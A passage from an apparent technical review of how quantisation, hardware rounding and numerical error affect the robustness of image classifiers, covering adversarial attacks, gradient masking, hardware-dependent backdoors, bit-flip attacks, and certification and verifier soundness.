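| 4 | 77.0 | 37.8 | 7.2 | 39.5 | 11.1 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 69.8 | 48.3 | 11.1 | 29.6 | 20.7 | 2.18 |

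Xiao and colleagues conclude that quantising a network to fewer bits makes it more robust to attack but less robust to corruptions and system noise. A shorter version of the study, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports the same conclusion from the ResNet-18 results alone.

The advantage under attack exists only for tiny perturbations. The PGD column shows accuracy when the attack can change each pixel value by at most half a brightness step. At the two larger limits, accuracy fell almost to zero for every network.

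Corruptions did little extra harm to networks quantised to 8 bits. At 2 bits, ResNet-50 lost 10.7 points of accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with 6.8 on clean ones. Label changes between neighbouring frames are a more sensitive measure than accuracy. At 4 bits, accuracy on corrupted pictures was only 0.9 points lower than at 32 bits, but the label changed about 1.5 times as often.

#### A likely confusion in the system-noise results

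The spread in the last column more than triples between 32 and 8 bits, then hardly changes down to 4 bits. This is odd, because if coarse rounding caused the spread, it should keep growing as the rounding gets coarser.

The extra training is a more likely cause. As an earlier section described, ResNet-50 networks trained with Pillow's bilinear resizing lost much more accuracy under other resizing methods than networks trained with OpenCV's. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of those networks and the ResNet-18 networks in *RobustMQ*.

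| Network | Pillow bilinear | OpenCV bilinear | Pillow nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 70.2 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit with LSQ | 70.7 | 69.7 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-50 trained with OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.7 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained with Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 75.3 | 72.2 |

The 32-bit network behaves like the one trained on images prepared with OpenCV, and the 8-bit network like the one trained on images prepared with Pillow. The 8-bit network's extra training therefore probably used different image-preparation software from the original training. If so, quantisation did not cause most of the increase in spread. A fair test would give the 32-bit network the same extra training without the rounding.

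That control would also help explain the attack results. With DoReFa, ResNet-50's accuracy under all attacks rose from 3.0% to 6.1% at 8 bits, but was 5.8% at 6 bits. Rounding to 8 bits seems too small a change to cause the whole increase from 3.0% to 6.1%.

#### Compression and corrupted pictures

Extra training also makes a more favourable result harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) applied 15 compression recipes to ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 and tested them on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They calculated mean corruption error relative to each uncompressed network instead of AlexNet, so a score of 100 means no change. On both data sets, 69% of the compressed networks scored 100 or less.

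Most of the recipes included further training, which often raised accuracy on clean pictures too. Pruned networks averaged 88.2% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 85.2% for the originals. Plain conversion to INT8, which involved no further training, gave average scores of 105.5 on CIFAR-10 and 109.0 on CIFAR-100. Converting pruned or clustered networks to INT8 also raised their scores, by about 5 to 7 points. (Clustering makes many weights share a few values.)

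On CIFAR-100, converting networks to INT8 lowered average clean accuracy from 69.1% to 64.4%. That is about 15% more errors on clean images, compared with only about 9% more on corrupted ones. The increase in errors on corrupted images therefore doesn't show that INT8 networks are especially vulnerable to corruption.

One recipe, quantisation-aware training followed by INT8 conversion, did much worse. It scored 141.8 on CIFAR-10, although the same networks had scored 88.1 before conversion. When Da Silva and colleagues combined the same kind of training with pruning or clustering, conversion hardly changed the score, so the bad result may come from a fault in that conversion.

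### When rounding enlarges an attack

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, reached the opposite conclusion about attacks four years before *RobustMQ*. They rounded the activations of a wide version of ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, allowing changes of up to eight brightness steps. Rounding to 5 bits lowered accuracy on clean pictures only from 94.8% to 94.7%, but it lowered accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 30.2%. At 4 bits, accuracy under attack was 19.0%.

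Their explanation builds on the effect described earlier for requantisation, where rounding erases some differences and enlarges others. Small disturbances tend to disappear, while larger ones are more likely to move an activation to another quantisation level.

Lin and colleagues used 128 pictures to measure how 3-bit quantisation changed the relative difference between clean and attacked activations after the first convolution. Quantisation shrank the difference when the attack was small, and enlarged it once the attack's limit exceeded about three brightness steps. Even a small attack can produce a difference that quantisation enlarges in later layers, because the difference tends to grow as it passes through the network, which they call error amplification.

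Their remedy limits the growth. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and a chain of layers can stretch a distance by at most the product of the layers' constants:

$$\text{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{i=1}^{L} \text{Lip}(\phi_i).$$

If no layer's constant exceeds 1, a disturbance can't grow. The researchers encouraged this by adding a penalty to the training loss,

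$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \|W_l^{\top} W_l - I\|^2,$$

which is zero when each layer's weight matrix $W_l$ preserves lengths. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Limits on Lipschitz constants also underlie some of the guarantees in the next section.) The table compares ordinary training with training at $\beta = 0.001$, in per cent.

| Activation bits | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, clean | With penalty, attacked |
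|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 8.5 | 95.6 | 50.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the penalty, which adds almost ten points at full precision. Rounding then adds as much as 2.7 points instead of taking many away, as the account of error amplification predicts. The main weakness of the evidence is that this attack takes a single gradient step. Stronger attacks would probably lower these figures.

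Error amplification may reconcile these results with *RobustMQ*. The smallest attack limit in *RobustMQ* was half a brightness step, a sixteenth of the limit that Lin and colleagues used, and rounding might remove disturbances that small. At the larger limits, where error amplification should cause harm, every network in *RobustMQ* already had close to zero accuracy, so no difference could appear.

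### Rounding can hide the gradient

Rounding may instead have weakened the attacks. Most attacks follow the gradient, but rounding makes the exact gradient zero almost everywhere, which is also a problem in quantisation-aware training. The attacker then has no direction to follow, even if a slightly larger change would alter the label. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network looks robust because the attack fails to find adversarial examples, although they are as close to the original images as before.

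An attacker can use a technique from quantisation-aware training and treat the slope of the rounding function as 1, as Lin and colleagues did. This is only an approximation, and it gets worse as the rounding steps get coarser.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, tested for gradient masking by adding attacks that need no gradient. SPSA changes all the pixels at random, measures how the scores change, and estimates a useful direction from many trials. ZOO raises and lowers one pixel value at a time. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that quantisation gives no robust protection and that rounding activations can mask gradients severely.

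Gradient-free attacks can fail for the same reason. If ZOO changes the input too little to move any activation to another quantisation step, its two measurements are equal and the estimated slope is zero. *Breaking TinyML* (2026), a study of attacks on small devices, suggests that this kind of masking explains ZOO's weaker results on INT8 hardware.

Some results in *RobustMQ* suggest masking. At 2 bits, a ResNet-18 quantised with LSQ kept 33.0% accuracy under PGD, and one quantised with DoReFa kept 26.6%. Under all attacks together the order reversed, with 3.7% for LSQ and 5.6% for DoReFa. Xiao and colleagues note that LSQ generally did better against the simpler attacks but was more vulnerable to AutoAttack, as one would expect if LSQ's rounding made PGD less effective.

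The corruption results also give some reason to doubt that the protection against attack is real. On pictures with Gaussian noise, the 2-bit ResNet-18 with DoReFa was 15.4% accurate, compared with 25.9% for the original. If the decision boundary is flat, more errors in noise mean that the nearest error is closer, which should make the network easier to attack. Curved boundaries could explain the mismatch, but so could attacks that fail to find the nearest error.

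Gradient masking may not explain all of the robustness of quantised networks. A 4-bit ResNet-50 trained with PACT withstood the full set of attacks on 13.7% of pictures, compared with 3.0% for the original network, though a stronger attack could lower that figure. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) cites the best-known warning, from 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner built attacks that allow for masked gradients and got round seven of nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference.

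### Do attacks transfer between versions?

An attacker often has the public 32-bit network but not the quantised copy inside a product. The attack then works only if it transfers, meaning that a picture altered to fool the public network also fools the quantised one.

Bernhard and colleagues found that attacks transferred very poorly between full-precision and quantised networks, and between networks with different bit-widths. They suggest this is because rounding can shift an altered value back to where it started, and because the networks' gradients can point in different directions. They propose running networks with several bit-widths together as a defence, since a picture that fools one may not fool the others.

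Their networks were trained with the rounding in place, so they were not just rounded copies of one original. A converted INT8 network usually stays much closer to its source; Rane's ResNet-50 kept about 96% of its decisions. How far the attack goes also matters. An attack that stops just past the boundary fails if quantisation moves the boundary slightly, while one that uses the whole perturbation it is allowed may end up well beyond it. Bernhard and colleagues ran one of their attacks, Carlini–Wagner, at a setting that allows it to stop as soon as the label changes.

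*David and Goliath* (2024) transferred attacks from 32-bit networks to 16-bit and 8-bit integer versions, and how well they transferred depended on the attack and the network. For two of its three data sets, the average cosine between the gradients of the original and quantised networks was 0, and the paper concludes that this misalignment makes transfer harder. But PGD attacks transferred much better on one of those two, a person-detection set, than on the other data sets. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0 may mean only that rounding has made the quantised network's gradient uninformative. The two networks' decision boundaries could still be close together.

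Rounding the picture instead of the network also makes attacks transfer less well, if the rounding is coarse enough. In *TREND* (2020), attacks transferred very poorly to and from CIFAR-10 networks with only 1 or 2 bits per input value. Transfer was also highly asymmetric, so an attack might carry over from one network to another but not the other way round. The researchers found that coarse input moved the boundary further away in most directions, though transferred attacks could still succeed.

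The attacker doesn't have to start from the public network. *Breaking TinyML* describes attackers who send an INT8 device 50,000 pictures, train a copy on its outputs, and then attack the copy, which has usable gradients. These attacks worked about equally well on the INT8 hardware and on full-precision networks. This seems to conflict with the paper's other report that the attack is less effective at full precision, from which it concludes that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. Either way, the attack worked on the INT8 device, so poor transfer from one particular source network is a weak defence.

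### Noise as a defence

Some engineers want to use inexact hardware. Approximate arithmetic saves power by using simplified circuits that give slightly wrong multiplication results. Analogue in-memory chips store weights as electrical conductances and add up currents, so their results vary a little between devices and between runs. An attack prepared on an exact digital copy of the classifier may fail on either kind of chip.

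Hardware errors that make an attack fail protect only against an attacker who does not know about the hardware or cannot imitate it. An approximate multiplier usually makes the same error every time, so an informed attacker can reproduce it in software or train a copy of the network on the chip's outputs. Random errors make single gradient measurements unreliable, but the attacker can average many of them. Bernhard et al. and Lin et al. both raise this problem with an earlier claim that networks with one-bit weights and activations resist attack. The rounding in that work was partly random, which can make a simple gradient attack fail without making the network any safer.

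Noise is most likely to undo attacks that barely succeed. Suppose an altered picture gives the wrong class a logit lead of 0.05, and hardware noise shifts that lead by a random amount with standard deviation 0.05. The noise restores the right class about 16% of the time. If the attacker raises the lead to 0.25, the noise restores the right class less than once in a million runs.

#### Dithering the picture

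*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that rounds the picture's colour values before the network receives it. Floyd–Steinberg dithering goes through the pixels in order, rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, and adds the rounding error to neighbouring pixels it has not yet reached. In a row of five pixels with value 0.4, plain rounding to 0 or 1 gives all zeros. Adding each pixel's whole error to the next gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which keeps the average at 0.4.

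The researchers dithered each picture, and often then blurred it to smooth out the dots, before passing it to the small version of DINOv2. The attacker knew the network's weights and could change each pixel value by up to three brightness steps. The strongest attack, SIA, averages gradients over randomly resized, rotated and otherwise altered copies of the picture, so that the change is more likely to survive processing. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly under this attack. The unaware attacker did not know of the defence. The aware attacker rounded the picture during the search, either always or half the time. The last column gives the worst result over ten settings.

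| Defence | Clean pictures | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.4 | – |
| Blur | 90.8 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, and blur | 90.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| Dithering, 4 levels | 93.3 | 55.4 | 45.9 |
| Dithering, 20 levels | 94.9 | 0.7 | – |

Blur alone provides most of the protection, and dithering to three levels adds about ten points. With 20 levels, almost none of that gain remains. An ordinary image file has 256 levels, so its rounding is far too fine to act as a defence. Rounding coarse enough to help also reduces accuracy on clean pictures. Three levels with blur lowered it by four points, about as much as ResNet-50 lost in *SysNoise* when every kind of system noise was combined.

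The result for the aware attacker is probably too optimistic. When the attacker always rounded the picture during the search, even the undefended network kept 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under the ordinary attack. When the attacker rounded to three levels half the time, matching the defence, the defended network scored 81.0%, better than against the unaware attacker. An attacker who knows about a defence can ignore it, so a competent informed attack should never do worse than an uninformed one. The rounding evidently made these searches less effective, which is another case of gradient masking. The 77.3% accuracy applies only to the attacks tried, and a better attack might lower it a good deal.

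### Adversarial training and system noise

Two closely related studies disagree about whether adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures, also helps with system noise.

*SysNoise* tested ResNet-50 and RegNetX-3.2G and reports that adversarial training increased the accuracy loss for 80% of the types of system noise tested. The damage was marked when the decoder or resizing method changed. In the ImageNet-S paper, however, Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of ready-made ResNet-50 networks varied less across resizing methods as adversarial training got stronger.

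*SysNoise* subtracts accuracy on the altered system from accuracy on the training system, while Wang and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of accuracy across six resizing methods. A network that scores 60% on its training system and 57% with every other method would lose three points by the first measure, but its accuracy would not vary among the other methods.

The table shows how much this matters by scoring the ImageNet-S results both ways. The reference is accuracy with DALI, the library used to prepare the training data in *SysNoise*. Figures are in per cent or percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

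| Attack limit in training | Accuracy with DALI | Average loss, other decoders | Average loss, six resizing methods | Spread across resizing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 2.27 |
| 0.5 brightness steps | 73.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.07 |
| 4 steps | 64.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| 8 steps | 54.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.42 |

Stronger adversarial training makes the decoding loss worse, leaves the resizing loss about the same, and cuts the spread to less than a fifth of its original size. The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of formula. With Pillow's bilinear method as the reference, the average loss over the other five resizing methods falls from 2.9 points to 0.1. The ready-made networks may not have been trained with DALI, so this doesn't reproduce the *SysNoise* experiment, but it shows that one set of accuracies can support either conclusion.

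The smaller spread is probably real. Adversarially trained networks may rely less on the fine detail that resizing methods treat differently. However, the smaller spread comes with a large drop in accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe a fall in spread from 1.07 to 0.42 with a loss of about 19 points of accuracy, but they started from a network that had already had some adversarial training. Compared with the ordinary network, the strongest version lost about 22 points with Pillow's bilinear resizing. An engineer who wants a stable classifier would hardly accept that loss to avoid a difference of a few points between libraries.

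### Augmentation, adaptation and mixed training

Training on digitally altered pictures gave mixed results too. *SysNoise* tested AugMix, DeepAugment, APR-SP and two combinations of these methods. APR-SP encourages a network to rely more on a picture's structure than on the strength of its wave patterns. The methods tended to reduce the losses from decoding and ceiling mode but not those from resizing and number formats, and none helped with all five types of noise. Robustness to one disturbance can even increase sensitivity to another. For example, the noise-trained ImageNet network in an earlier section lost far more accuracy to JPEG compression than an ordinary network did.

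Another approach, test-time adaptation, adjusts the network while it is in use. One such method, TENT, uses unlabelled pictures as they arrive to make the network's predictions more confident. It had helped with the heavy corruptions of ImageNet-C, but in *SysNoise* it increased the accuracy lost to system noise for almost every network. The table gives average accuracy losses in percentage points, without and with TENT.

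| Network | Decoding | Resizing | Colour conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 → 4.81 | 0.75 → 4.67 | 0.09 → 3.78 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.39 → 5.58 | 1.48 → 2.26 | 0.07 → 0.77 |
| ViT-Base | 0.61 → 1.71 | 0.43 → 1.07 | 0.93 → 0.90 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.18 → 7.32 | 0.42 → 3.68 | 1.21 → 2.28 |

*SysNoise* suggests that the changes are too small for adaptation to be worthwhile. The colour column supports this. ResNet-50 lost less than a tenth of a point from colour conversion alone, so nearly all of the 3.78 points must come from the adaptation itself.

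Mixed training was the most effective method and the simplest. The software picks a decoder or resizing method at random at each training step, so the network learns from all of them. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks this way, and *SysNoise* repeats their results.

Across three decoders, the mixed network's accuracy was between 76.4% and 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, compared with 0.36 for the most stable network trained on a single decoder. Across six resizing methods, its accuracy ranged from 75.8% to 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points, compared with 2.02 for the network trained only on Pillow's bilinear method. Compared with that network, mixed training raised the worst result by 3.7 points but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on pictures resized with Pillow's bilinear method.

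Mixed training has a smaller advantage over training with OpenCV's bilinear method alone, averaging 76.2% over the six methods against 76.0%, so a well-chosen single method brings most of the benefit. Both experiments tested only decoders and resizing methods that the mixed network was trained on. A chip with its own resizing circuit could still produce pictures unlike any in the training set.

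## When someone chooses the rounding error, and what can be guaranteed

Rounding differences between chips almost never change a decision, because nobody arranges for them to occur where they would do damage. Someone who controls the network's weights, the other programs on the chip or the bits in its memory can arrange this. The resulting errors come from the same hardware and are no larger than accidental ones, so measuring their size can't show whether they are part of an attack.

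One response is to prove that no error within a given limit can change the classifier's decision, whether an attacker chose the error or it arose by chance. Such proofs exist, but the methods often can't show that an image is safe even when it is, and many assume exact arithmetic, which ordinary deployments don't use.

### Backdoors that depend on the chip

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and that appears only when triggered, usually by something in the picture. Möller and colleagues built backdoors triggered by the chip the model runs on, so the network gives one chosen picture its original label on one GPU and a different label on another.

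The attacker has to alter the model before the victim installs it, for example by publishing an altered copy on a model-sharing site, and has to know which chips the victim uses. Many companies develop on cheaper GPUs than they use in production, so an engineer who reran a misclassified picture on the development machine would see the right label and find nothing wrong.

The researchers tested ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer on five NVIDIA platforms, including a virtual section of an A100. They made 100 attempts for each pair of platforms, with a new picture each time. In FP32, the average success rate for each network and platform was between 94% and 100%. The exception was ResNet-18 on the A100 and its virtual section, where the results are bit-identical and there was no difference to exploit. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance,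 so an accuracy test would be unlikely to expose them.

For the vision transformer, the researchers also measured how often the attack succeeded without steering the rounding errors. In 56% of attempts, it was enough to change the weights so that the chosen picture became a near tie, because ordinary rounding differences between the GPUs then led them to classify it differently. Steering the rounding errors as well raised the success rate to 96%.

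The attack gets harder as the attacker tries to do more with it. It still succeeded more than half the time with up to four chosen pictures in one model, but became ineffective with more than four. When one platform had to give the wrong label and all the others the right one, the success rate ranged from 64% to 99%.

The table shows how many backdoors survived each defence.

| Defence | Vision transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
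|---|---|---|---|
| Running the FP32 model in mixed precision | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of further training | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Three steps of further training | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Changing the batch size did not reliably disable the backdoor. Depending on the network and the GPUs, the backdoor's success rate stayed near 100%, fell to about 50% or 20%, or dropped almost to zero. Random changes to the picture had little effect up to about 1,000 of the smallest steps that FP32 can represent, but beyond that the success rate fell quickly. For a pixel value between 0.5 and 1, 1,000 such steps are less than a fiftieth of one brightness level. A different JPEG decoder can change pixels by a whole level, so it might well disable the backdoor by accident.

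Möller and colleagues recommend further training on clean data. This takes little compute, but it changes the weights, so engineers would have to test the model again. The paper also cites earlier work on backdoors that stay hidden until someone quantises or compiles the model.

### Other work on the same GPU

The order in which a GPU adds numbers affects the rounding, and that order can depend on what else the GPU is doing. An attacker may therefore be able to change a classifier's decisions without altering the input or the weights, as Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) did in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*.

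The researchers started with a linear classifier that adds 1,000 products and an input exactly on its decision boundary. They moved the input away from the boundary in up to 3,000 tiny steps and ran the classifier 1,000 times at each step. In ordinary runs, the decision stopped varying after 700 steps. When the researchers imposed different orders of addition, some order still changed the decision until step 2,400. Between those two steps, a tester who only repeats the calculation could get the same answer 1,000 times, even though another order would give a different one.

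The researchers then ran large matrix multiplications on the same GPU, choosing their size to favour one answer. For inputs close enough to the boundary, the classifier gave the chosen answer in at least 82.7% of runs. At step 2,400 the attack had no effect, because no order of addition could change the result.

They also attacked graph neural networks, which label connected items, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The test set had 500 items, and an attack counted as successful if it changed a label in at least 75% of repeated runs. On unaltered inputs, the attack reduced the average number of correct labels only from 405 to 403. The effect was larger on inputs that a conventional attack had already pushed towards the boundary. The paper reports a largest loss of 4.6%, but its counts for that case, 316 and 303, differ by 4.1%, or 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. These averages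 are over 100 trained models, whose results varied by more than the loss.

The study did not test image classifiers, which may be less exposed than graph networks. Graph networks rely on adding values at scattered positions, and the results of this operation varied between runs in the researchers' earlier tests. Their list of operations did not include ordinary convolutions.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues note that the same thing could happen unintentionally in a cloud data centre where several customers share a GPU. Another customer's job might happen to reorder a sum and flip a near tie, which would be implementation noise. It would be an attack if someone had chosen the job for that purpose, even though the numbers inside the classifier could be identical.

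### Random and chosen bit errors

An older study allows a direct comparison between random and adversarial errors because it counts them. Running a chip's memory below its rated voltage saves energy but causes some stored bits to flip. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) estimate that a chip whose network tolerates flips in 1% of bits can use about 30% less memory energy.

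Their CIFAR-10 network has about 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits when stored in INT8. Randomly flipping 0.1% of the bits, about 44,000, raised the error rate from 4.3% to 5.5%, and randomly flipping 1% raised it to 32%. An attacker who chose the bits needed only 160 flips to raise it to 91%, slightly worse than random guessing among ten classes.

Bit flips are much more damaging than ordinary quantisation errors, because flipping the leading bit of an 8-bit number changes it by half the range. Where the flips occur matters even more. The strongest attacks pushed the network towards giving every picture the same label, and the first and last layers were especially vulnerable. A weaker search over all the weights, which did not aim at any particular label, raised the error rate only to 8.5% with 320 flips, so a tester who tried only that search would have thought the network fairly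 safe.

The researchers also tried to make networks more resistant. Clipping limits the size of each weight during training, which tends to distribute the computation over many weights. They combined clipping with random flips during training, or with flips chosen by an attack. The table gives the percentage error rates under the strongest attack they found.

| Training | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 640 |
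|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Clipping | 20.5 | 60.8 | 83.9 |
| Clipping and random flips | 14.7 | 33.9 | 80.4 |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 15.2 | 26.2 | 77.4 |

Training with random bit errors protected against errors chosen by an attacker almost as well as training against the attack itself. This is surprising, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that adding random noise to training pictures gave very little protection against attacked pictures. Stutz and colleagues point to the number of errors as the explanation, since their training flipped 2% of the bits, about 880,000 at a time, while the attacker could flip at most 640.

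The errors used in training had to vary, however. A network trained on one fixed pattern of flips had an error rate of 7.4% on that pattern and 61.6% on random patterns with the same number of flips. Training on the faults of one chip may therefore do little to protect a network running on another. Training with several decoders and resizing methods guards against a similar problem.

An attacker can also lower the voltage, causing random bit flips. The attacker then chooses how many errors occur but not where, so the damage should resemble that of random noise even though the cause is malicious.

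### Interval bounds for one neuron

A guarantee against chosen errors has to cover every error within the limit. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each uncertain number with a range and calculating the range of possible results, layer by layer.

Take a neuron with two inputs, 2 and 3, and stored weights of 0.8 and −0.5. If the quantisation step is 0.1 and nothing was clipped, each original weight lies within half a step, or 0.05, of the stored one. The first weight is therefore between 0.75 and 0.85, and the second between −0.55 and −0.45. The smallest and largest possible sums are

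$$0.75\times 2 - 0.55\times 3 = -0.15, \qquad 0.85\times 2 - 0.45\times 3 = 0.35.$$

The stored weights give 0.1, so the range extends 0.25 on either side. In general, for a step $s$ and known inputs $x_i$, it extends by

$$\frac{s}{2}\sum_i |x_i|.$$

After ReLU, the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.35, so the next layer has uncertain inputs as well as uncertain weights. Multiplying this output by a weight between 0.35 and 0.45 gives a product between 0 and about 0.16. The calculation continues this way to the logits. If the lowest possible logit of the leading class is above the highest possible logit of every rival, no combination of rounding errors within the limit can change the decision.

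### A guarantee for all quantised versions

Dang, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks*, apply this idea to a whole family of networks. They ask how far the output of any quantised version can differ from that of the original if no rounding exceeds a given size. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to the inputs, the weights and the activations. If $Q_\epsilon$ is the set of all such versions $\hat f$ of a network $f$, the quantity to bound for a picture $x$ is

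$$\max_{\hat f \in Q_\epsilon} \|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|.$$

If we can prove that no version moves a logit by more than $e$, then the margin rule from the first section guarantees that no picture with a logit margin above $2e$ can change class. Engineers would not have to know which rounding method a chip uses, as long as its errors stay within $\epsilon$.

Dang and colleagues express the problem as a bilinear optimisation and solve it to get provable bounds. The problem is bilinear because uncertain weights multiply uncertain activations, so the result is linear in either one when the other is fixed. They also developed a faster method, based on interval bounds, that can run during training. The network then learns weights that keep the possible differences small for a continuous range of quantisation methods instead of a single one.

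In tests on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, the method gave useful lower bounds on accuracy for several network designs, and training with it made networks much more robust to quantisation. These data sets contain small pictures in ten classes, so the results are weak evidence about ImageNet networks. The guarantee also covers only the pictures in a finite data set, and it would not cover a quantiser that clips an outlier by more than $\epsilon$.

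Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) use intervals for a different guarantee in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*. They train and certify the quantised network itself against altered pictures, because a proof for the floating-point version may no longer hold after quantisation.

### Why the bounds are loose

Interval methods are fast, but they often fail to certify pictures that are safe. The tutorial *Certification of Robustness using Intervals* warns that they can often certify only a small part of a data set.

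One reason is that interval calculations treat related quantities as independent. Suppose a hidden value $h$ lies between 0 and 0.35, class A scores $h + 0.1$ and class B scores $h$. Class A always wins by 0.1. But the interval calculation gives A a range from 0.1 to 0.45 and B a range from 0 to 0.35. These ranges overlap, so the method can't rule out a flip. In effect, it allows $h$ to be small for A and large for B at the same time.

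Calculating the range of the difference between the two scores solves the problem in this simple example, but the same problem occurs throughout the hidden layers. Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly reduce it by passing formulas from layer to layer instead of plain ranges. This takes more computation, and the formulas still have to approximate ReLU.

The other reason is that the worst case is very unlikely to arise by chance. For a sum of 576 products with inputs of equal size, the interval allows for all 576 weight errors pushing in the same direction. Independent rounding errors would typically produce a total about 42 times smaller. For a single neuron, an attacker who controlled every rounding could reach the ends of the interval, but the interval is a poor guide to what ordinary rounding will do.

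Both effects accumulate from layer to layer. If each layer only doubled the width of the ranges, they would be about a thousand times wider after ten layers. A failed certification therefore doesn't mean that a flip is likely, or even possible.

### When a proof does not match the deployed network

Programs called verifiers try to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every picture within a set distance of a given one. A complete verifier should either find a proof or produce a counterexample, while an incomplete one may do neither. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Most verifiers treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after each operation.

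Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether this gap could invalidate a proof. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 to resist attacks. From each data set, they took 32 test pictures that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had certified. They adjusted the brightness of each picture until the verifier could only just certify it, so that the most dangerous permitted alteration almost produced a tie between the correct label and a wrong one. They then searched near that alteration for a picture that the real network would misclassify.

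Running the search against five ways of calculating the convolutions in PyTorch gave 320 cases. In 82 of them, the network misclassified a picture that the verifier had certified as impossible to misclassify.

| Convolution method | Digits, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
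| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Winograd's method, which has extra rounding steps, accounts for 32 of the 82 failures. In 18 cases, the alteration that the verifier had identified as the most dangerous produced a wrong label without further search. The overall failure rate of 26% does not apply to ordinary pictures, because the researchers had brought every picture to the edge of what the verifier could certify.

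The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the brightness-adjusted ones, so it produced no false certificates for them. Its loose bound was an advantage here because it left some room for rounding errors. CROWN did produce false certificates for a network that Jia and Rinard had designed to cause them.

#### Proofs that allow for rounding

Some verifiers account for rounding, usually by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The resulting range always contains the exact answer, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that it may not contain the answer a chip produces if the chip adds in a different order.

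In FP32, computing 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives exactly 2, because FP32 can store every intermediate result. The verifier's range contains only 2. A deployed chip that starts with the large number loses each 1 to rounding, as in the earlier addition example, and gets 0. That result is outside the verifier's range, even though the range is correct for the exact answer.

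Using more precision in the verifier does not help unless the deployed network uses it too. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact output and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed system can produce.

To test existing verifiers, they built digit classifiers with hidden behaviour that depended on the number format or the order of addition. With the same pictures and weights, one of these networks was 98.11% accurate on a GPU in PyTorch when it processed ten pictures at a time, but 0.11% accurate when it processed one at a time.

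The researchers then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 test digits. All ten missed the network that responded to the number format. Of the three networks that responded to the order of addition, all ten detected the easiest, four detected the next, and none detected the hardest. The researchers attribute the four successes to luck, because these methods do not guarantee the result.

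The hardest network behaved normally in all eight deployment environments tested, so its failure remained theoretical. All these networks were deliberately sabotaged. The experiments therefore refute the claim that a proof covers every deployment, but they don't measure how often rounding invalidates proofs for honestly trained networks.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is a safety margin. An engineer could verify a network for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value but claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee because the error may be much larger in some networks, and an attacker can design a network that magnifies it. If a network wasn't designed that way and its measured rounding error is small, a margin should still remove many of the marginal cases in their experiment.

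Exact arithmetic would remove the problem, but both the verifier and the deployed network would have to use it. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered it in 2020, and they expected exact verification to be too slow.

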